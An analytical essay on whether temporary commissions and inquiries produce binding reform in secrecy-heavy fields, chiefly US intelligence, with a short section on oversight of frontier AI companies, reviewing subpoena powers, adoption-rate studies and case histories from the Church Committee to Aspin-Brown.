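# Whether appointed commissions produce binding reform in secret-heavy policy areas

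## What commissions can do, and what it means for reform to bind

A commission is a temporary body that a government or legislature appoints to investigate an event or advise on a policy problem. Its members take evidence, write a report with recommendations, and disband. Permanent regulators such as the US Federal Trade Commission share the name, but they can make and enforce rules, which a temporary commission almost never can. *What Makes Commissions Successful* (Tama and Kirchhoff, 2019), a memo written for a new American commission on artificial intelligence, dates the royal commissions of the British crown to at least 1494. It separates crisis commissions, which follow a disaster, attack or scandal, from agenda commissions, which take on a hard policy problem without such a trigger. American governments have followed the advice of crisis commissions more often, partly because a disaster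 puts politicians under pressure to change something.

Whether a commission's advice becomes law or working practice depends on people who did not write it. It depends on them most in secret-heavy policy areas, where the body under review holds most of the relevant facts and can lawfully withhold them. Intelligence is the standard example. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the companies that develop them, is a newer example that fits the definition less well.

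### Who appoints them, and which can compel evidence

An American president can set up a commission by executive order and choose all its members, but only Congress can give it subpoena power, the power to demand testimony or documents. Congress granted this power in 1963 to the Warren Commission on the assassination of President Kennedy. In 1979, it passed a joint resolution allowing the commission on the Three Mile Island reactor accident to subpoena federal agencies as well as private witnesses. In 2010, the House passed a bill to give subpoena power to the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. During the House debate, recorded in the Congressional Record as *Granting Subpoena Power to Commission Investigating BP Deepwater Oil Spill* (2010), Representative Rahall warned that without subpoenas BP might "write its own history" of the accident. The Senate had still not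 passed the bill that September, when The Vindicator's editorial *Presidential oil spill panel must have subpoena power* criticized it for failing to do so.

Even a commission with subpoena power needs the courts to enforce its subpoenas. *Proposed Legislation to Grant Additional Power to The President's Commission* (1983), a Justice Department legal opinion on a commission about organised crime, explains that when a witness refuses to comply, the commission has to ask a judge for an order, and the witness can be punished for contempt only for defying that order. Citing an 1894 Supreme Court case, the opinion advises against seeking a power for the commission to punish witnesses itself. It also describes advisory bodies generally as having no "power to bind the Government".

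Congress also creates commissions by statute, and its members appoint some or all of the commissioners. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commissions* (2026) lists 174 of them from 1989 to 2025, including some that only plan anniversaries. In *Information Access for Congressional Advisory Commissions*, Straus and Wolanin (2022) found only 12 since 1989 with subpoena power. Five of those 12 dealt with government secrecy, intelligence, terrorism or cyber defence, so Congress seems, if anything, more willing to grant the power in secret-heavy fields. It doesn't do so consistently, though. A single 2018 defence act created both the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, on defence against cyberattack, and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, but gave subpoena power only to the first.

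The rest usually rely on a clause that entitles them to information from any federal agency and requires the agency's head to supply it. Straus and Wolanin point out that such clauses typically contain no means of enforcement. For the commission on wartime contracting in Iraq and Afghanistan, Congress tried a mild substitute and required the commissioners to notify its committees whenever they failed to obtain testimony or documents.

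In Britain, Canada and Australia the traditional form is the royal commission, which the Crown appoints on ministers' advice. Canadian and Australian commissions can summon witnesses under standing statutes. British royal commissions have no such general power, and British governments now mostly use statutory inquiries for investigations that need to compel evidence. For a statutory inquiry, a minister chooses the chair and sets the terms of reference. Section 21 of the *Inquiries Act 2005* lets the chair require any person to give evidence or hand over documents.

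That power reaches the government itself. In 2023 the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government, went to court to resist a demand from the chair of the Covid-19 inquiry for unredacted messages between ministers and advisers. According to the law firm Trowers & Hamlins, the department argued that the chair could not compel irrelevant material and that her notice was far too broad. The court sided with the inquiry (*Rex (Cabinet Office) v Chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry*, reported by ICLR, 2023).

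Ministers also control an inquiry's form and scope. They can choose a non-statutory inquiry, which is quicker and cheaper but cannot compel anyone to give evidence, and convert it later if witnesses refuse to cooperate. In the UK government's *Government Response to the House of Lords Statutory Inquiries Committee report* (2025), ministers refused to give chairs a veto over the terms of reference and kept the right to change them partway through in extreme circumstances.

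A legislature can instead investigate through a select committee of its own members, the form with the strongest formal powers. Congress can punish contempt without first asking a court, and committee members can draft the resulting bill and vote for it, which no outside commissioner can do. Straus and Wolanin note that Congress has still struggled to get information from the executive branch, even with subpoenas. One reason is that the Justice Department, itself part of that branch, decides whether to prosecute an official who refuses.

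The last type is the task force of serving officials, appointed by a president, minister or agency head. It has no power to compel cooperation but may not need it, because its members often already hold security clearances and their superiors can order colleagues to help. It also escapes most outside scrutiny. The U.S. Code (2023) excludes groups made up wholly of federal officials from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, the 1972 law that requires balanced membership and open meetings when the government takes advice from outsiders. Task force members may know where the important files are, but they also have careers to return to in the department they reviewed.

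### From recommendation to lasting practice

Suppose a commission on surveillance recommends that an outside inspector examine every interception programme once a year. Many steps remain before that recommendation takes effect, and it can fail at any of them.

A commission may not even get an answer. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress usually has no obligation to act on a commission's work or respond to it. But when a presidential advisory committee makes public recommendations, *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (Stuessy and Marchsteiner, 2024) explains, the president must send Congress either proposals for action or reasons for inaction. Other advisory committees trigger no such duty. In Britain, a parliamentary committee complained in the House of Lords' *Failing to follow up on public inquiry recommendations risks avoidable mistakes* that the government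 need not give reasons even when it rejects an inquiry's recommendations. Some jurisdictions do impose a general duty to respond, and a few statutes give the advice itself some force, as American law has done for military base closures.

A government can accept a recommendation without making it law. In 2014 a House of Lords committee recommended a small amendment to the Inquiries Act that would require ministers to announce an inquiry and their choice of chair separately. A successor committee recorded that the government had committed itself to the change in 2014. In February 2025 the UK government listed the amendment as "under consideration" and added that ministers already make the announcements separately as standard practice, but the law still does not require them to.

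Adoption happens when someone with authority turns the decision into a statute, an executive order or an agency rule. The choice affects how easily the reform can be undone later. A president can revoke a predecessor's order with a signature, whereas repealing a statute takes a majority in both houses and usually the president's consent.

The most likely route into American statute for a measure on intelligence or defence is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. Because the bill is almost certain to pass, members attach other measures to it, including new commissions and, later, the recommendations those commissions make. The 2018 act that created the commissions on cyber defence and AI was an NDAA.

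Our inspector now exists in law but has no office. Congress authorises an activity in one bill and funds it in another, so a post can exist in law for years without money for a salary. Somebody then has to appoint the inspector, recruit staff and get them security clearances, and the inspector has to carry out inspections. A measure is implemented only when it has money and staff and is in use. Tama and Kirchhoff's figures on the success of commissions cover an earlier stage, what the US government had adopted within two years of each report, so a measure could count as a success in them even if it never operated.

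For reform to bind, the people under review must also be legally obliged to follow the new rule, and someone must be able to enforce it. The information clauses in American commission statutes meet only the first requirement, because an agency head has a duty to supply documents but the commission has no recourse if they do not arrive. Ministers follow the British practice on announcing inquiries, but nobody obliges them to, so it does not meet the first requirement. If the surveillance inspector can only write to the agency's director about a breach, the reform may still do some good, because directors dislike such letters. It binds only if the inspector, a court or a legislative committee can make the agency stop.

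The next government may see no merit in the inspector, and it can weaken the office without repealing anything by leaving the post vacant or cutting the budget. The commission's members are the people most likely to object, but the commission will have disbanded after reporting. Legislatures could monitor implementation instead, but they seldom do. During the House of Lords' *Public Inquiries* (2025) debate, a speaker said that select committees had reviewed the implementation of six out of 68 British inquiries since 1990.

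### Why secrecy makes each step harder

Every commission depends to some extent on the cooperation of the body it reviews, and in a secret-heavy field it depends on it almost entirely. The agency knows which files exist, and a commission can only ask for documents it has some reason to suspect are there. Commissioners and staff need security clearances, which the executive grants at its own pace while the commission's deadline approaches. Officials then decide which parts of the finished report the public may read. British law gives the executive some of this control. Under the *Inquiries Act 2005*, the minister who set up an inquiry can restrict public access to it, as can its chair. The *Inquiries Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* (2005) confirm that this covers both closed hearings and evidence withheld from the public.

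Commissions sometimes do gain access to the information they seek. The 9/11 Commission, which investigated the attacks of September 2001, reviewed more than 2.5 million pages and interviewed over 1,200 people. It issued subpoenas to the Federal Aviation Administration, the Defense Department and New York City, and settled all three without litigation. According to the official notes to section 21 of the *Inquiries Act 2005*, witnesses have met the vast majority of informal requests from past British inquiries. This evidence covers only the requests that inquiries made, not the documents nobody knew to ask for. The 9/11 Commission was also in an unusually strong position because it had subpoena power and the support of a grieving public.

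The advantage of closed hearings is candour. Straus and Wolanin cite members of an American commission on college sport who felt unable to talk openly in public hearings because the press was tracking which side each member took. Intelligence officials presumably feel this constraint more strongly. Secrecy may therefore improve the evidence a commission hears but weaken the effect of its advice.

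Secrecy undermines reform mostly after a commission has reported. When an inquiry into a rail crash recommends automatic brakes, passengers, unions, insurers and journalists can all find out whether the operator has fitted them. Almost nobody outside an intelligence agency can find out whether it has stopped searching a database in a forbidden way, except perhaps a few cleared overseers, who may learn of it mainly from the agency. Other outsiders have to trust that the change was made, and a rule that looks binding on paper binds the agency only if its enforcer has access to the relevant classified information.

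Few people are also likely to push for reform in secret policy areas. Unlike rail passengers, most people whose messages an agency has collected don't know they are affected, so they don't organise. A legislator who spends two years on the details of intelligence oversight can therefore expect few votes or donations in return, while the agency cares a great deal about the outcome and will still be there in ten years. A leak or a scandal can reverse this imbalance for a time, which is one reason to expect more from crisis commissions even in this field. But this pressure tends to peak around the report and the statute, and fewer people are paying attention by the time of the budget, the appointments and the first awkward inspection.

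### How far frontier AI companies fit the description

A company that trains a frontier model holds most of the facts a commission would want, including what went into the training data, how the model behaved in internal tests, what went wrong and who knew about it. Much of this is a trade secret, and Stuessy and Marchsteiner list trade secrets among the grounds on which an American advisory committee may close a meeting to the public. Outsiders can't test a model until the company releases it, even if its own staff use it every day. Some findings would also be dangerous to publish, such as a reliable way of getting a model to help with a cyberattack. This gives the company a good reason to withhold them, but outsiders will have trouble telling when secrecy also serves the company's own interests.

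Company secrecy differs from intelligence secrecy in what the state can do about it. A company cannot classify anything, and a legislature can order it by ordinary statute to report incidents, hand over test results or admit inspectors, with court-imposed fines if it refuses. The legislature does not need a commission's recommendation first, and it does not face a rival branch of government with its own constitutional claims to secrecy. Companies can, however, defend themselves in ways an intelligence agency cannot, by suing, lobbying openly, and invoking rights of property and speech. They also have customers, competitors and employees who may leave and talk, so there is more outside pressure than there is around intelligence, though much of it comes from the industry's side. Where a defence ministry uses the models, official classification can add to the trade secrecy.

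Records can be hard to obtain even when private firms hold them, as the American inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis shows. Straus and Wolanin report that the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission planned to use subpoenas only as a last resort, as the 9/11 Commission had, and issued several to financial firms only after requests and public pressure had failed. One scholar who studied the episode concluded that this let the firms delay until the commission ran out of time. The commission had legal power over private companies but also a closing date, whereas a permanent regulator with the same powers could have kept asking.

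## Counting recommendations across many commissions

A few researchers have tracked what became of recommendations across many commission reports. This avoids relying on selected examples, such as the 9/11 Commission for people who think commissions work, or the many forgotten reports for people who think they don't. For American national security, the researchers found success rates from a tenth to more than half. Much of that variation comes from what each researcher chose to count.

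### Twelve reports on intelligence before September 2001

The bleakest figures come from *Spying Blind* (Zegart, 2007), a book on why the CIA and the FBI adapted so slowly to terrorism after the Cold War. Amy Zegart, a political scientist, collected twelve unclassified reports on intelligence and counterterrorism from 1991 to 2001. They made 514 recommendations, 340 of which concerned the intelligence agencies. By the attacks of September 2001, the government had fully implemented 35 of the 340 (10%), partly implemented 30 (9%), and acted on seven to an unknown extent. It had taken no action on the other 268 (79%).

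Zegart writes in the book that the 35 successes included several minor proposals to keep studying a problem. In *9/11* (2007), a blog post, she described most of the 35 that way.

She traced each recommendation through government documents and interviews with people who had worked on the reports and officials in the agencies concerned, seeking at least two sources for each. When sources disagreed, she recorded the more favourable answer, and she chose people close to the process partly because they were more likely to exaggerate progress than to understate it. Her 10% figure is therefore probably high, at least for the recommendations she counted. She left out 20 that contained nothing to act on or dealt narrowly with saving money, and another 25 whose fate she could not establish after asking three key sources.

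It is a poor estimate of how commissions fare, though, because only six of the twelve reports came from commissions. Three came from think tanks and three from within government, including a study by the staff of the House Intelligence Committee and the FBI's own strategic plan. Zegart's figures for each report add up to 97 recommendations from the six commissions, out of 340 in total, and 128 from the House staff study and the FBI plan. The FBI's failure to carry out its own plan would be good evidence about the FBI, which was Zegart's subject, but no evidence about whether governments listen to commissions.

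From the totals alone, the six commissions' full-implementation rate could be anywhere from zero, if none of the 35 fully implemented recommendations were theirs, to 36%, if all were.

The 340 recommendations also overlap. Ninety-four were about better coordination among the intelligence agencies or between them and the rest of the government, and ten of the twelve reports said officials paid too little attention to setting priorities. If eight panels proposed a stronger head of intelligence and Congress didn't want one, a count like Zegart's would show eight failures, even though Congress made only one decision.

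### Tama's national security commissions

Jordan Tama, who co-wrote the 2019 memo for the American AI commission, came to a much more favourable conclusion. His *Terrorism and National Security Reform* (2011) covers only temporary advisory panels created by the executive or Congress, with at least two members, at least one of them a private citizen, and no more than four years to report. This excludes think tanks, congressional committees and reports by a single official. For each commission, he took the recommendations that received the most attention and recorded whether the government adopted each of them fully, partly or not at all within two years.

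Tama and Kirchhoff give results for 55 commissions. The government fully adopted 56% of the key recommendations of crisis commissions, which follow a disaster or scandal, and partly adopted another 15%. For agenda commissions, which are formed in quieter times, the figures were 31% and 17%. The government therefore adopted at least part of about seven in ten key recommendations from crisis commissions and just under half of those from agenda commissions.

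Some accounts, including McDowall's *Learning from the Cyberspace Solarium Commission*, cite 51 commissions instead. The book's data covered commissions that reported between January 1981 and the end of 2006. Tama later extended the data to January 2009, when George W. Bush left office, which added the four extra commissions. He published the extended data as *U.S. National Security Commissions, 1981-2009* (2013). McDowall also describes the most successful commissions as having about half of their recommendations "implemented", but Tama measured only adoption.

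As a second measure, he interviewed 209 people, including commissioners, their staff and government officials, and asked them to rate the commissions' impact on policy from one to five. The 9/11 Commission scored highest, at 4.61, and a 1992 commission on the assignment of women in the armed forces scored lowest, at 1.33. The median was 2.95.

Loch Johnson doubted these scores when he reviewed the book alongside Holsti, Dahl and colleagues (2012) in *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16*. The scores rested on as few as two interviews per commission, with a median of six interviews. The Bremer Commission, which reported on terrorism in 2000, scored 3.08, although by Tama's account the government adopted none of its main recommendations over the next year and a half. The Aspin-Brown Commission, which reviewed the intelligence agencies in 1995 and 1996, scored only 2.78. Johnson had worked for Aspin-Brown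 and was hardly neutral about it, but it is odd for a commission with none of its main recommendations adopted in that time to score above the median, and the adoption rates are the safer measure.

In the book's statistical chapter, *The Impact of National Security Commissions* (2011), Tama tested whether commissions have more impact when they respond to a crisis, when the executive rather than Congress creates them, and when their mandate is narrow. The evidence supported all three after he controlled for other variables. He argues that executive commissions have more impact mostly because the executive can appoint them quickly and their members tend to be less polarised, so they can agree on a report before politicians lose interest. A narrow mandate also makes agreement easier and leaves members with fewer proposals to promote afterwards. He found expertise less important than political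 credibility, by which he means members who are independent, eminent and drawn from both parties.

Congress has nonetheless come to create most of these panels. In *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels* (2011), Tama counts 45 national security panels since 1993, 29 of them created by Congress.

Two panels that followed al-Qaeda's 1998 bombing of American embassies in Africa fit Tama's findings. The executive appointed the Crowe Panel to investigate the bombings, and its report led to important improvements in embassy security. Congress created the Bremer Commission to study terrorism in general, and its report led to no reform. The panels differed both in who appointed them and in how broad their mandates were, and either difference could explain the result. With 51 cases, a statistical analysis can separate such overlapping factors only roughly. The 9/11 Commission doesn't fit the pattern,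 since Congress created it with a broad mandate and it still came top of Tama's ratings.

### Fourteen intelligence reviews since 1947

Warner and McDonald (2005), in *US Intelligence Community Reform Studies Since 1947*, didn't count recommendations. Michael Warner worked in the office that helped to manage the American intelligence agencies as a group, and J. Kenneth McDonald had been the CIA's chief historian. They examined 14 official studies and judged that four had achieved substantial success in promoting the changes they proposed:

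- The Dulles Report of 1949 led to a reorganisation of the young CIA, including a board to produce joint estimates for the whole government.
- The Schlesinger Report of 1971 gave the Director of Central Intelligence, who ran the CIA and nominally coordinated the other agencies, a larger part in preparing their budgets.
- The Church Committee's report of 1976 helped to bring about permanent intelligence committees in both houses of Congress.
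- The 9/11 Commission's report of 2004 led Congress to create a separate Director of National Intelligence.

Not all of these reports came from commissions, either. James Schlesinger wrote his as an official in the president's budget office, and the Church Committee was a committee of senators.

Warner and McDonald attribute the four successes partly to process. The White House or Congress sponsored all four, whereas reviews that began inside the intelligence agencies uniformly had little effect. Most of the four were connected with a war. Studies also did better when other studies appeared at about the same time, when they were well written, and when their chairman later became Director of Central Intelligence, as Allen Dulles and Schlesinger did. In Warner and McDonald's account, substance also mattered, and the most influential studies generally proposed moving power away from the State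 Department and the armed services and towards the Director of Central Intelligence or the Secretary of Defense.

Fourteen cases are too few to test half a dozen explanations, especially when the explanations came from the same cases. Sponsorship alone was not enough, because the House's Pike Committee investigated the agencies at the same time as the Church Committee and achieved little or nothing. The connection with war is also loose, because it has to cover both the Korean War, which broke out well after Dulles reported, and the budget cuts that came with the withdrawal from Vietnam. The finding about internal reviews seems to me the most reliable guide to other fields.

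though even that one rests on a handful of reports.

### Why the results differ

Suppose a commission makes 40 recommendations and puts five of them in its executive summary. The government carries out two of those five and two of the other 35. Zegart's method counts all 40 recommendations and gives a success rate of 10%, while Tama's counts only the five in the summary and gives 40%.

Tama found that journalists and legislators rarely discuss more than a handful of a commission's recommendations, so there is a case for judging its political influence by the main ones alone. He found no clear sign that commissions with shorter lists do better overall. In a secret field, however, the minor recommendations may decide whether a reform works. An executive summary will mention a new inspector, but the inspector's right to search a database without notice is more likely to appear far down the full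 list.

In his reply to the reviewers in the roundtable with Holsti and colleagues, Tama gives two other reasons why his results differ from Zegart's. The first is that she asked whether the government had implemented a recommendation, while he asked only whether it had adopted one. He defends this easier test on the ground that a commission has usually disbanded by the time implementation starts and can't influence it. His test is fair to the commissioners, but Zegart's is more useful for finding out whether anything changed inside an agency. The second reason is that most intelligence commissions of the 1990s did not follow a major crisis, whereas his own data include the years after the 9/11 attacks and the failure to find Iraqi weapons of mass destruction.

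Zegart's cut-off date can't explain much of her low figure, even though implementation takes longer than adoption and one of her twelve reports appeared only months before the attacks. Reports from 1998 or earlier account for 281 of the 340 recommendations, so the government had more than three years to act on 83% of them, compared with the two years Tama allowed.

A fixed deadline can still mislead in individual cases. The late report in Zegart's collection came from the Hart-Rudman Commission, which warned early in 2001 of a direct attack on American soil and proposed a homeland security agency. The new administration largely ignored it. After the September 11 attacks, Senator Joseph Lieberman took up the proposal, and Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002. The proposal would therefore count as a failure on 10 September 2001 but as a success two years after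 the report. Action on the Dulles Report was also delayed almost 18 months, until the Korean War broke out.

Counting partial adoption as success also raises the rate for agenda commissions from 31% to 48% and Zegart's from 10% to 19%. Deciding what counts as partial takes judgment. Congress created the Director of National Intelligence that the 9/11 Commission wanted but gave the post less authority than the commission had proposed, and two careful people could code that differently.

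Zegart and Tama both give each recommendation they include the same weight. Creating the Department of Homeland Security, which combined some 22 organisations and 180,000 employees, counts as one adopted recommendation, the same as an agreement to study something further. Neither recorded whether a measure was binding, and many of the successes in this literature were not binding reforms. Tama credits commissions with more money for embassy security and with hastening the withdrawal of American troops from Lebanon in the 1980s. Three of the four successful studies in Warner and McDonald's survey mainly rearranged authority among senior officials, and only the Church Committee's gave outsiders a lasting means of supervising the agencies. Reforms that restrict an agency are probably adopted less than 56% or even 31% of the time, because the agency has more reason to fight them.

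Secrecy also distorts the counts, which can end up too low or too high. Johnson credits the Aspin-Brown Commission with several quiet changes that an outside researcher could easily miss, such as the consolidation of satellite surveillance and better dialogue between intelligence officers and decision-makers. But researchers often can't check an official's claim that the agency has carried out a recommendation. Zegart also had to leave out classified reports, and she knew of at least six.

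### Whether the commissions caused the reforms

Disasters create pressure for reform whether or not anyone appoints a commission. If Congress tightens airport security after a bombing, as a commission recommended, the bombing alone may have been enough to prompt the change. To measure what the commission added, a researcher would need to look at similar disasters after which the government appointed no commission. Tama's dataset includes only cases with commissions. His comparison between crisis and agenda commissions shows that crises matter a great deal, but it cannot separate a commission's effect from that of the crisis that produced it.

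Governments may also appoint commissions to recommend what they already want. Glenn Hastedt, another of the roundtable's reviewers, notes that Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger sponsored the Long Commission, on the 1983 bombing of the Marine barracks in Beirut, to advance reforms he favoured. Weinberger opposed the American intervention in Lebanon, and the commission's criticism strengthened his position. Tama argues in a later article, *Crises, Commissions, and Reform*, that presidents can use commissions to assert power over agencies. This may be another reason executive commissions do better than congressional ones. A president is more likely to welcome advice from a panel he chose to have than from one Congress forced on him.

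Commissioners can raise their adoption rate by proposing only what will pass, and a panel that asked for nothing difficult could have a perfect rate. Zegart observes that some panels stick to "the art of the possible" while others recommend ideal solutions with little chance of adoption. More than two-thirds of the panels Tama studied issued unanimous reports, and members from opposing parties may have reached unanimity partly by dropping whatever divided them. Tama accepts that other people had already proposed most of what commissions recommend. The idea of a Director of National Intelligence, for example, goes back at least to Schlesinger's 1971 report. Warner and McDonald found that the studies that succeeded mostly favored shifts in power that were already under way, which also raises doubt about how much the commissions themselves changed.

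Still, many commissions begin with a government that would prefer to do nothing, including the one that gives Tama his best evidence that a commission can cause reform. In 2004 President Bush appointed the Robb-Silberman Commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction, mainly to relieve political pressure after inspectors found none in Iraq. Few people expected much from it. Two of the commission's 74 proposals threatened the independence of powerful agencies. One would combine the FBI's intelligence, counterintelligence and counterterrorism divisions into a single service under the budgetary authority of the Director of National Intelligence. The other would bring several parts of the Justice Department together under a new assistant attorney general for national security.

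The FBI's director opposed the first proposal, and Justice Department officials were divided on the second. Bush endorsed both, and both new organisations existed within a year. A senior administration official told Tama that the White House had not considered changes on this scale before the commission reported. A senior FBI official, whose agency had resisted the reorganisation, agreed that it happened because the commission had prompted Bush to press for it.

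Testimony from the losing side is more persuasive than a commissioner's account, although Tama collected it at least two years after the events and mostly from people he does not name. The commission also needed the president's support. Bush ordered the agencies to report how they would carry out each proposal, and his homeland security adviser met repeatedly with their officials to overcome resistance. Without her, the FBI could probably have delayed until interest faded.

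A proposal can also succeed because of a commission that didn't invent it. Tama argues that a unanimous report from prominent members of both parties makes an old proposal politically safer to support, as happened with the Director of National Intelligence in 2004. That seems right, so lack of originality is weak evidence against a commission's influence. But the percentages still don't show how much reform commissions caused. The 56% for crisis commissions is the share of main proposals that the government went on to adopt, and it would have adopted an unknown number of them anyway.

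### Comparing secret fields with open ones

The most direct way to learn whether secrecy lowers the success rate would be to compare commissions in secret fields with similar ones in fields such as transport or hospitals. Zegart, Tama, and Warner and McDonald did not make that comparison. Hastedt suggested in 2012 studying domestic commissions and those of other countries, and Tama agreed that this work remained to be done. Tama expected commissions in other fields to have a substantial impact after crises too.

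An older American count covers a broader range of commissions. Tama reports that Thomas Wolanin, in a 1975 study of 99 commissions, found that the executive or Congress had acted on an important recommendation from roughly half of them. This is a rate per commission, so a commission could count as influential even if only one of its thirty recommendations led to action. It isn't comparable to Tama's 56% or Zegart's 10%, which are rates per recommendation.

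British public inquiries would make a good comparison, since many of them deal with subjects where outsiders can check the results. But select committees have seldom checked, and the frequency of their checks measures follow-up rather than adoption. Ministers may have carried out an inquiry's recommendations in full, or ignored them, without any committee looking.

Tama's data might support a rough comparison, because some national security issues are more secret than others. Outsiders can see whether the armed forces assign women to combat units far more easily than they can see how an agency handles intercepted messages. A researcher could sort the 55 commissions by how far the body under review controlled access to the facts, then compare the groups' adoption rates. The groups would be small, especially if they were also divided into crisis and agenda commissions, but even a weak result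 would be more direct evidence about secrecy than any of these counts now provides.

The result could go either way. Tama suggests that security reforms may be easier to pass than domestic ones because they don't affect most people's lives so directly. He contrasts them with the spending cuts and tax increases proposed by a 2010 commission on the federal debt, which were bound to meet passionate opposition. Few voters would protest a new division of the Justice Department. But the same public indifference could later hinder implementation, so secret fields might have fairly high adoption rates and low implementation rates. Tama's and Zegart's figures would fit that pattern, but they counted different recommendations from different reports, so the figures would probably have differed anyway.

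## Case histories of American intelligence inquiries

A case history can trace a proposal from an old memo through a commission's report to a statute and identify who strengthened or weakened it, while a count records only whether it succeeded. Four American episodes have left enough evidence for such a history: the investigations of 1975, the Aspin-Brown Commission of 1995 and 1996, the 9/11 Commission, and the panel that President Obama appointed in 2013 after Edward Snowden's leaks about surveillance.

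These episodes are well known partly because most of them led to something, so they can't show how often inquiries succeed. We also can't observe what would have happened in 1976 without a Senate investigation. We can check what was already under way before each inquiry reported, but that only supports a judgment about what the inquiry probably changed. Many of the witnesses also have a stake in the story. Warner and McDonald's survey has two authors, one of whom served on the staff of an intelligence review in 2001. Zelikow (2012), in *The Evolution of Intelligence Reform, 2002–2004*, gives an inside account of the law that followed the 9/11 Commission, whose staff he had directed.

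### Three inquiries into one scandal

In December 1974 the New York Times published articles by Seymour Hersh on CIA abuses, including spying on Americans who opposed the Vietnam War. President Ford responded in January 1975 with a commission under his vice president, Nelson Rockefeller. The Senate set up a select committee under Frank Church that month. The House created its own committee in February, but members disagreed over the chairman, and the House replaced it in July with a new committee under Otis Pike.

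The Rockefeller Commission could investigate only the CIA's activities inside the United States. William Colby, then the agency's director, recalled in his memoirs that Rockefeller once took him aside to ask whether he really had to tell the commission so much. In June 1975 the commissioners confirmed that the CIA had opened Americans' mail and kept files on protesters, and they called for a joint committee of Congress to oversee intelligence. Ford published their report but left out its material on plots to assassinate foreign leaders, which he passed to Congress.

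Church's committee had subpoena power, a mandate that covered all the agencies, and 15 months. It interviewed about 800 people and revealed that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, had for decades received copies of international telegrams from the cable companies, and that the FBI had worked to disrupt lawful political groups. In November 1975 the committee published its findings on assassination plots although Ford had asked it not to. But Church mostly negotiated, and Warner and McDonald credit him with reaching bipartisan conclusions and getting the executive to agree to a public final report, which appeared in April 1976. The committee considered proposing a ban on all covert action but decided against it.

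Pike's committee spent much of its time on whether intelligence was worth its cost and whether the agencies had warned of past crises. It had subpoena power but fought the executive over almost every document. After it published a few classified words about the 1973 Middle East war, Ford stopped sending it secret material until the two sides agreed on new terms. In January 1976 the House voted 246 to 124 to withhold the committee's finished report unless the president cleared it. The Village Voice soon printed leaked portions, so the public could read much of a report that the House had in effect disowned.

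Warner and McDonald contrast Church's judicious approach with Pike's adversarial one. The comparison is unusually good because both committees faced the same scandal, president and agencies, but it doesn't separate the effect of the chairmen's methods from that of timing. Church released his most explosive findings a month before gunmen murdered Richard Welch, the CIA's station chief in Athens, in December 1975. Pike's report reached the House floor a month after the murder, which many people in Washington blamed on publicity about the agency.

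President Ford issued Executive Order 11905 in February 1976, before the Church Committee had finished its work. The order banned political assassination, set up a board to investigate illegal activity, and clarified the authority of the Director of Central Intelligence over the other agencies. White House staff had been drafting it since the previous autumn, during the congressional hearings. Warner and McDonald trace parts of it to three lesser studies of 1975, two of them by officials. President Carter replaced the order in 1978, and President Reagan replaced Carter's version in 1981 with one that generally weakened the director's authority over the other agencies.

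The Senate created a permanent intelligence committee in May 1976, and the House followed in July 1977. Warner and McDonald's low opinion of Pike's results doesn't quite fit their own narrative, in which Pike's recommendations included a detailed plan for a House oversight committee while Church's final report only hinted at new committees. The new committees had to compete with older ones that controlled defence policy and money, but from the 1980s they used the annual intelligence bills to force gradual changes on the agencies.

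The most binding result was the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA). It required the government to get a warrant from a special court before wiretapping people in the United States for foreign intelligence, and it made unauthorised wiretapping a crime. The judges who enforced the warrant requirement could see the secret evidence.

Church's committee had also wanted Congress to write a charter, a statute defining what each intelligence agency could and could not do. Senators introduced one in 1978 that was more than 260 pages long. The agencies and their allies objected to its detail, and its sponsors kept cutting it. By 1980 American diplomats were hostages in Iran and Soviet troops were in Afghanistan, and few senators wanted to restrain the CIA. Congress instead passed a law a few pages long that required the agencies to keep the two intelligence committees informed.

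FISA probably survived because the people it restrained also gained from it. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1972 that the government needed a warrant to wiretap domestic groups, but had left open whether it needed one for foreign agents. Officials and telephone companies risked lawsuits while that question remained open. Ford's attorney general had also backed an early version of the bill. The charter offered the agencies much less in return for its restrictions.

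Some of these changes would probably have happened without the three inquiries. Congress had begun to tighten its control of covert action in December 1974, before any of them began. In June 1975 the Murphy Commission, which Congress had authorised in 1972 to study how the government made foreign policy, recommended a joint committee to oversee intelligence, as Rockefeller's panel did. The Senate had rejected a similar plan by 59 votes to 27 in 1956, but after Hersh's articles the idea had respectable supporters on all sides. A permanent committee of some kind was likely, and so was a law on wiretaps, given the pressure from the courts. The restraints on the FBI and the NSA seem less likely without the Church Committee, because Hersh had written mainly about the CIA and Rockefeller's mandate was limited to it.

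### Aspin-Brown and the lack of pressure

In autumn 1994 Congress authorised the Aspin-Brown commission to review the intelligence agencies after the collapse of the Soviet Union. No disaster had prompted the review, but the FBI had arrested a CIA officer, Aldrich Ames, that February for spying for Moscow, and members of Congress were angry about the cost of a new headquarters for the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs spy satellites. Whether Aspin-Brown counts as an agenda commission therefore depends on how much weight the Ames case deserves. By March 1996, when the commission reported, little public pressure for reform remained.

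Les Aspin, a former defence secretary, chaired the Aspin-Brown Commission until he died in May 1995, when Harold Brown, another former defence secretary, took over. Warner and McDonald call it arguably the highest-ranking group ever to examine the agencies. The commission concluded that neither the collection nor the analysis of intelligence was broken, and it proposed no radical remedies. It recommended giving the Director of Central Intelligence one deputy for the CIA and another for the agencies as a group. It also wanted him to have better budget data and more say in choosing the heads of the large agencies inside the Defense Department, but promised to leave his basic relationship with the defence secretary unchanged.

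That promise ruled out discussion of the hardest question, which was who should control the Defense Department's intelligence money. By Zelikow's rough estimate, before September 2001 the department had sole control of programmes worth about half of all intelligence spending, and its agencies carried out most of the rest. Even with two deputies and better budget information, the director still could not move much of that money.

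A month after the commission reported, the staff of the House intelligence committee published a rival study, *IC21*. Warner and McDonald suspect that the committee's new Republican chairman didn't want a panel appointed mostly by President Clinton to have the last word. Both reports favored strengthening the director, but they differed on whether military intelligence needed a single chief.

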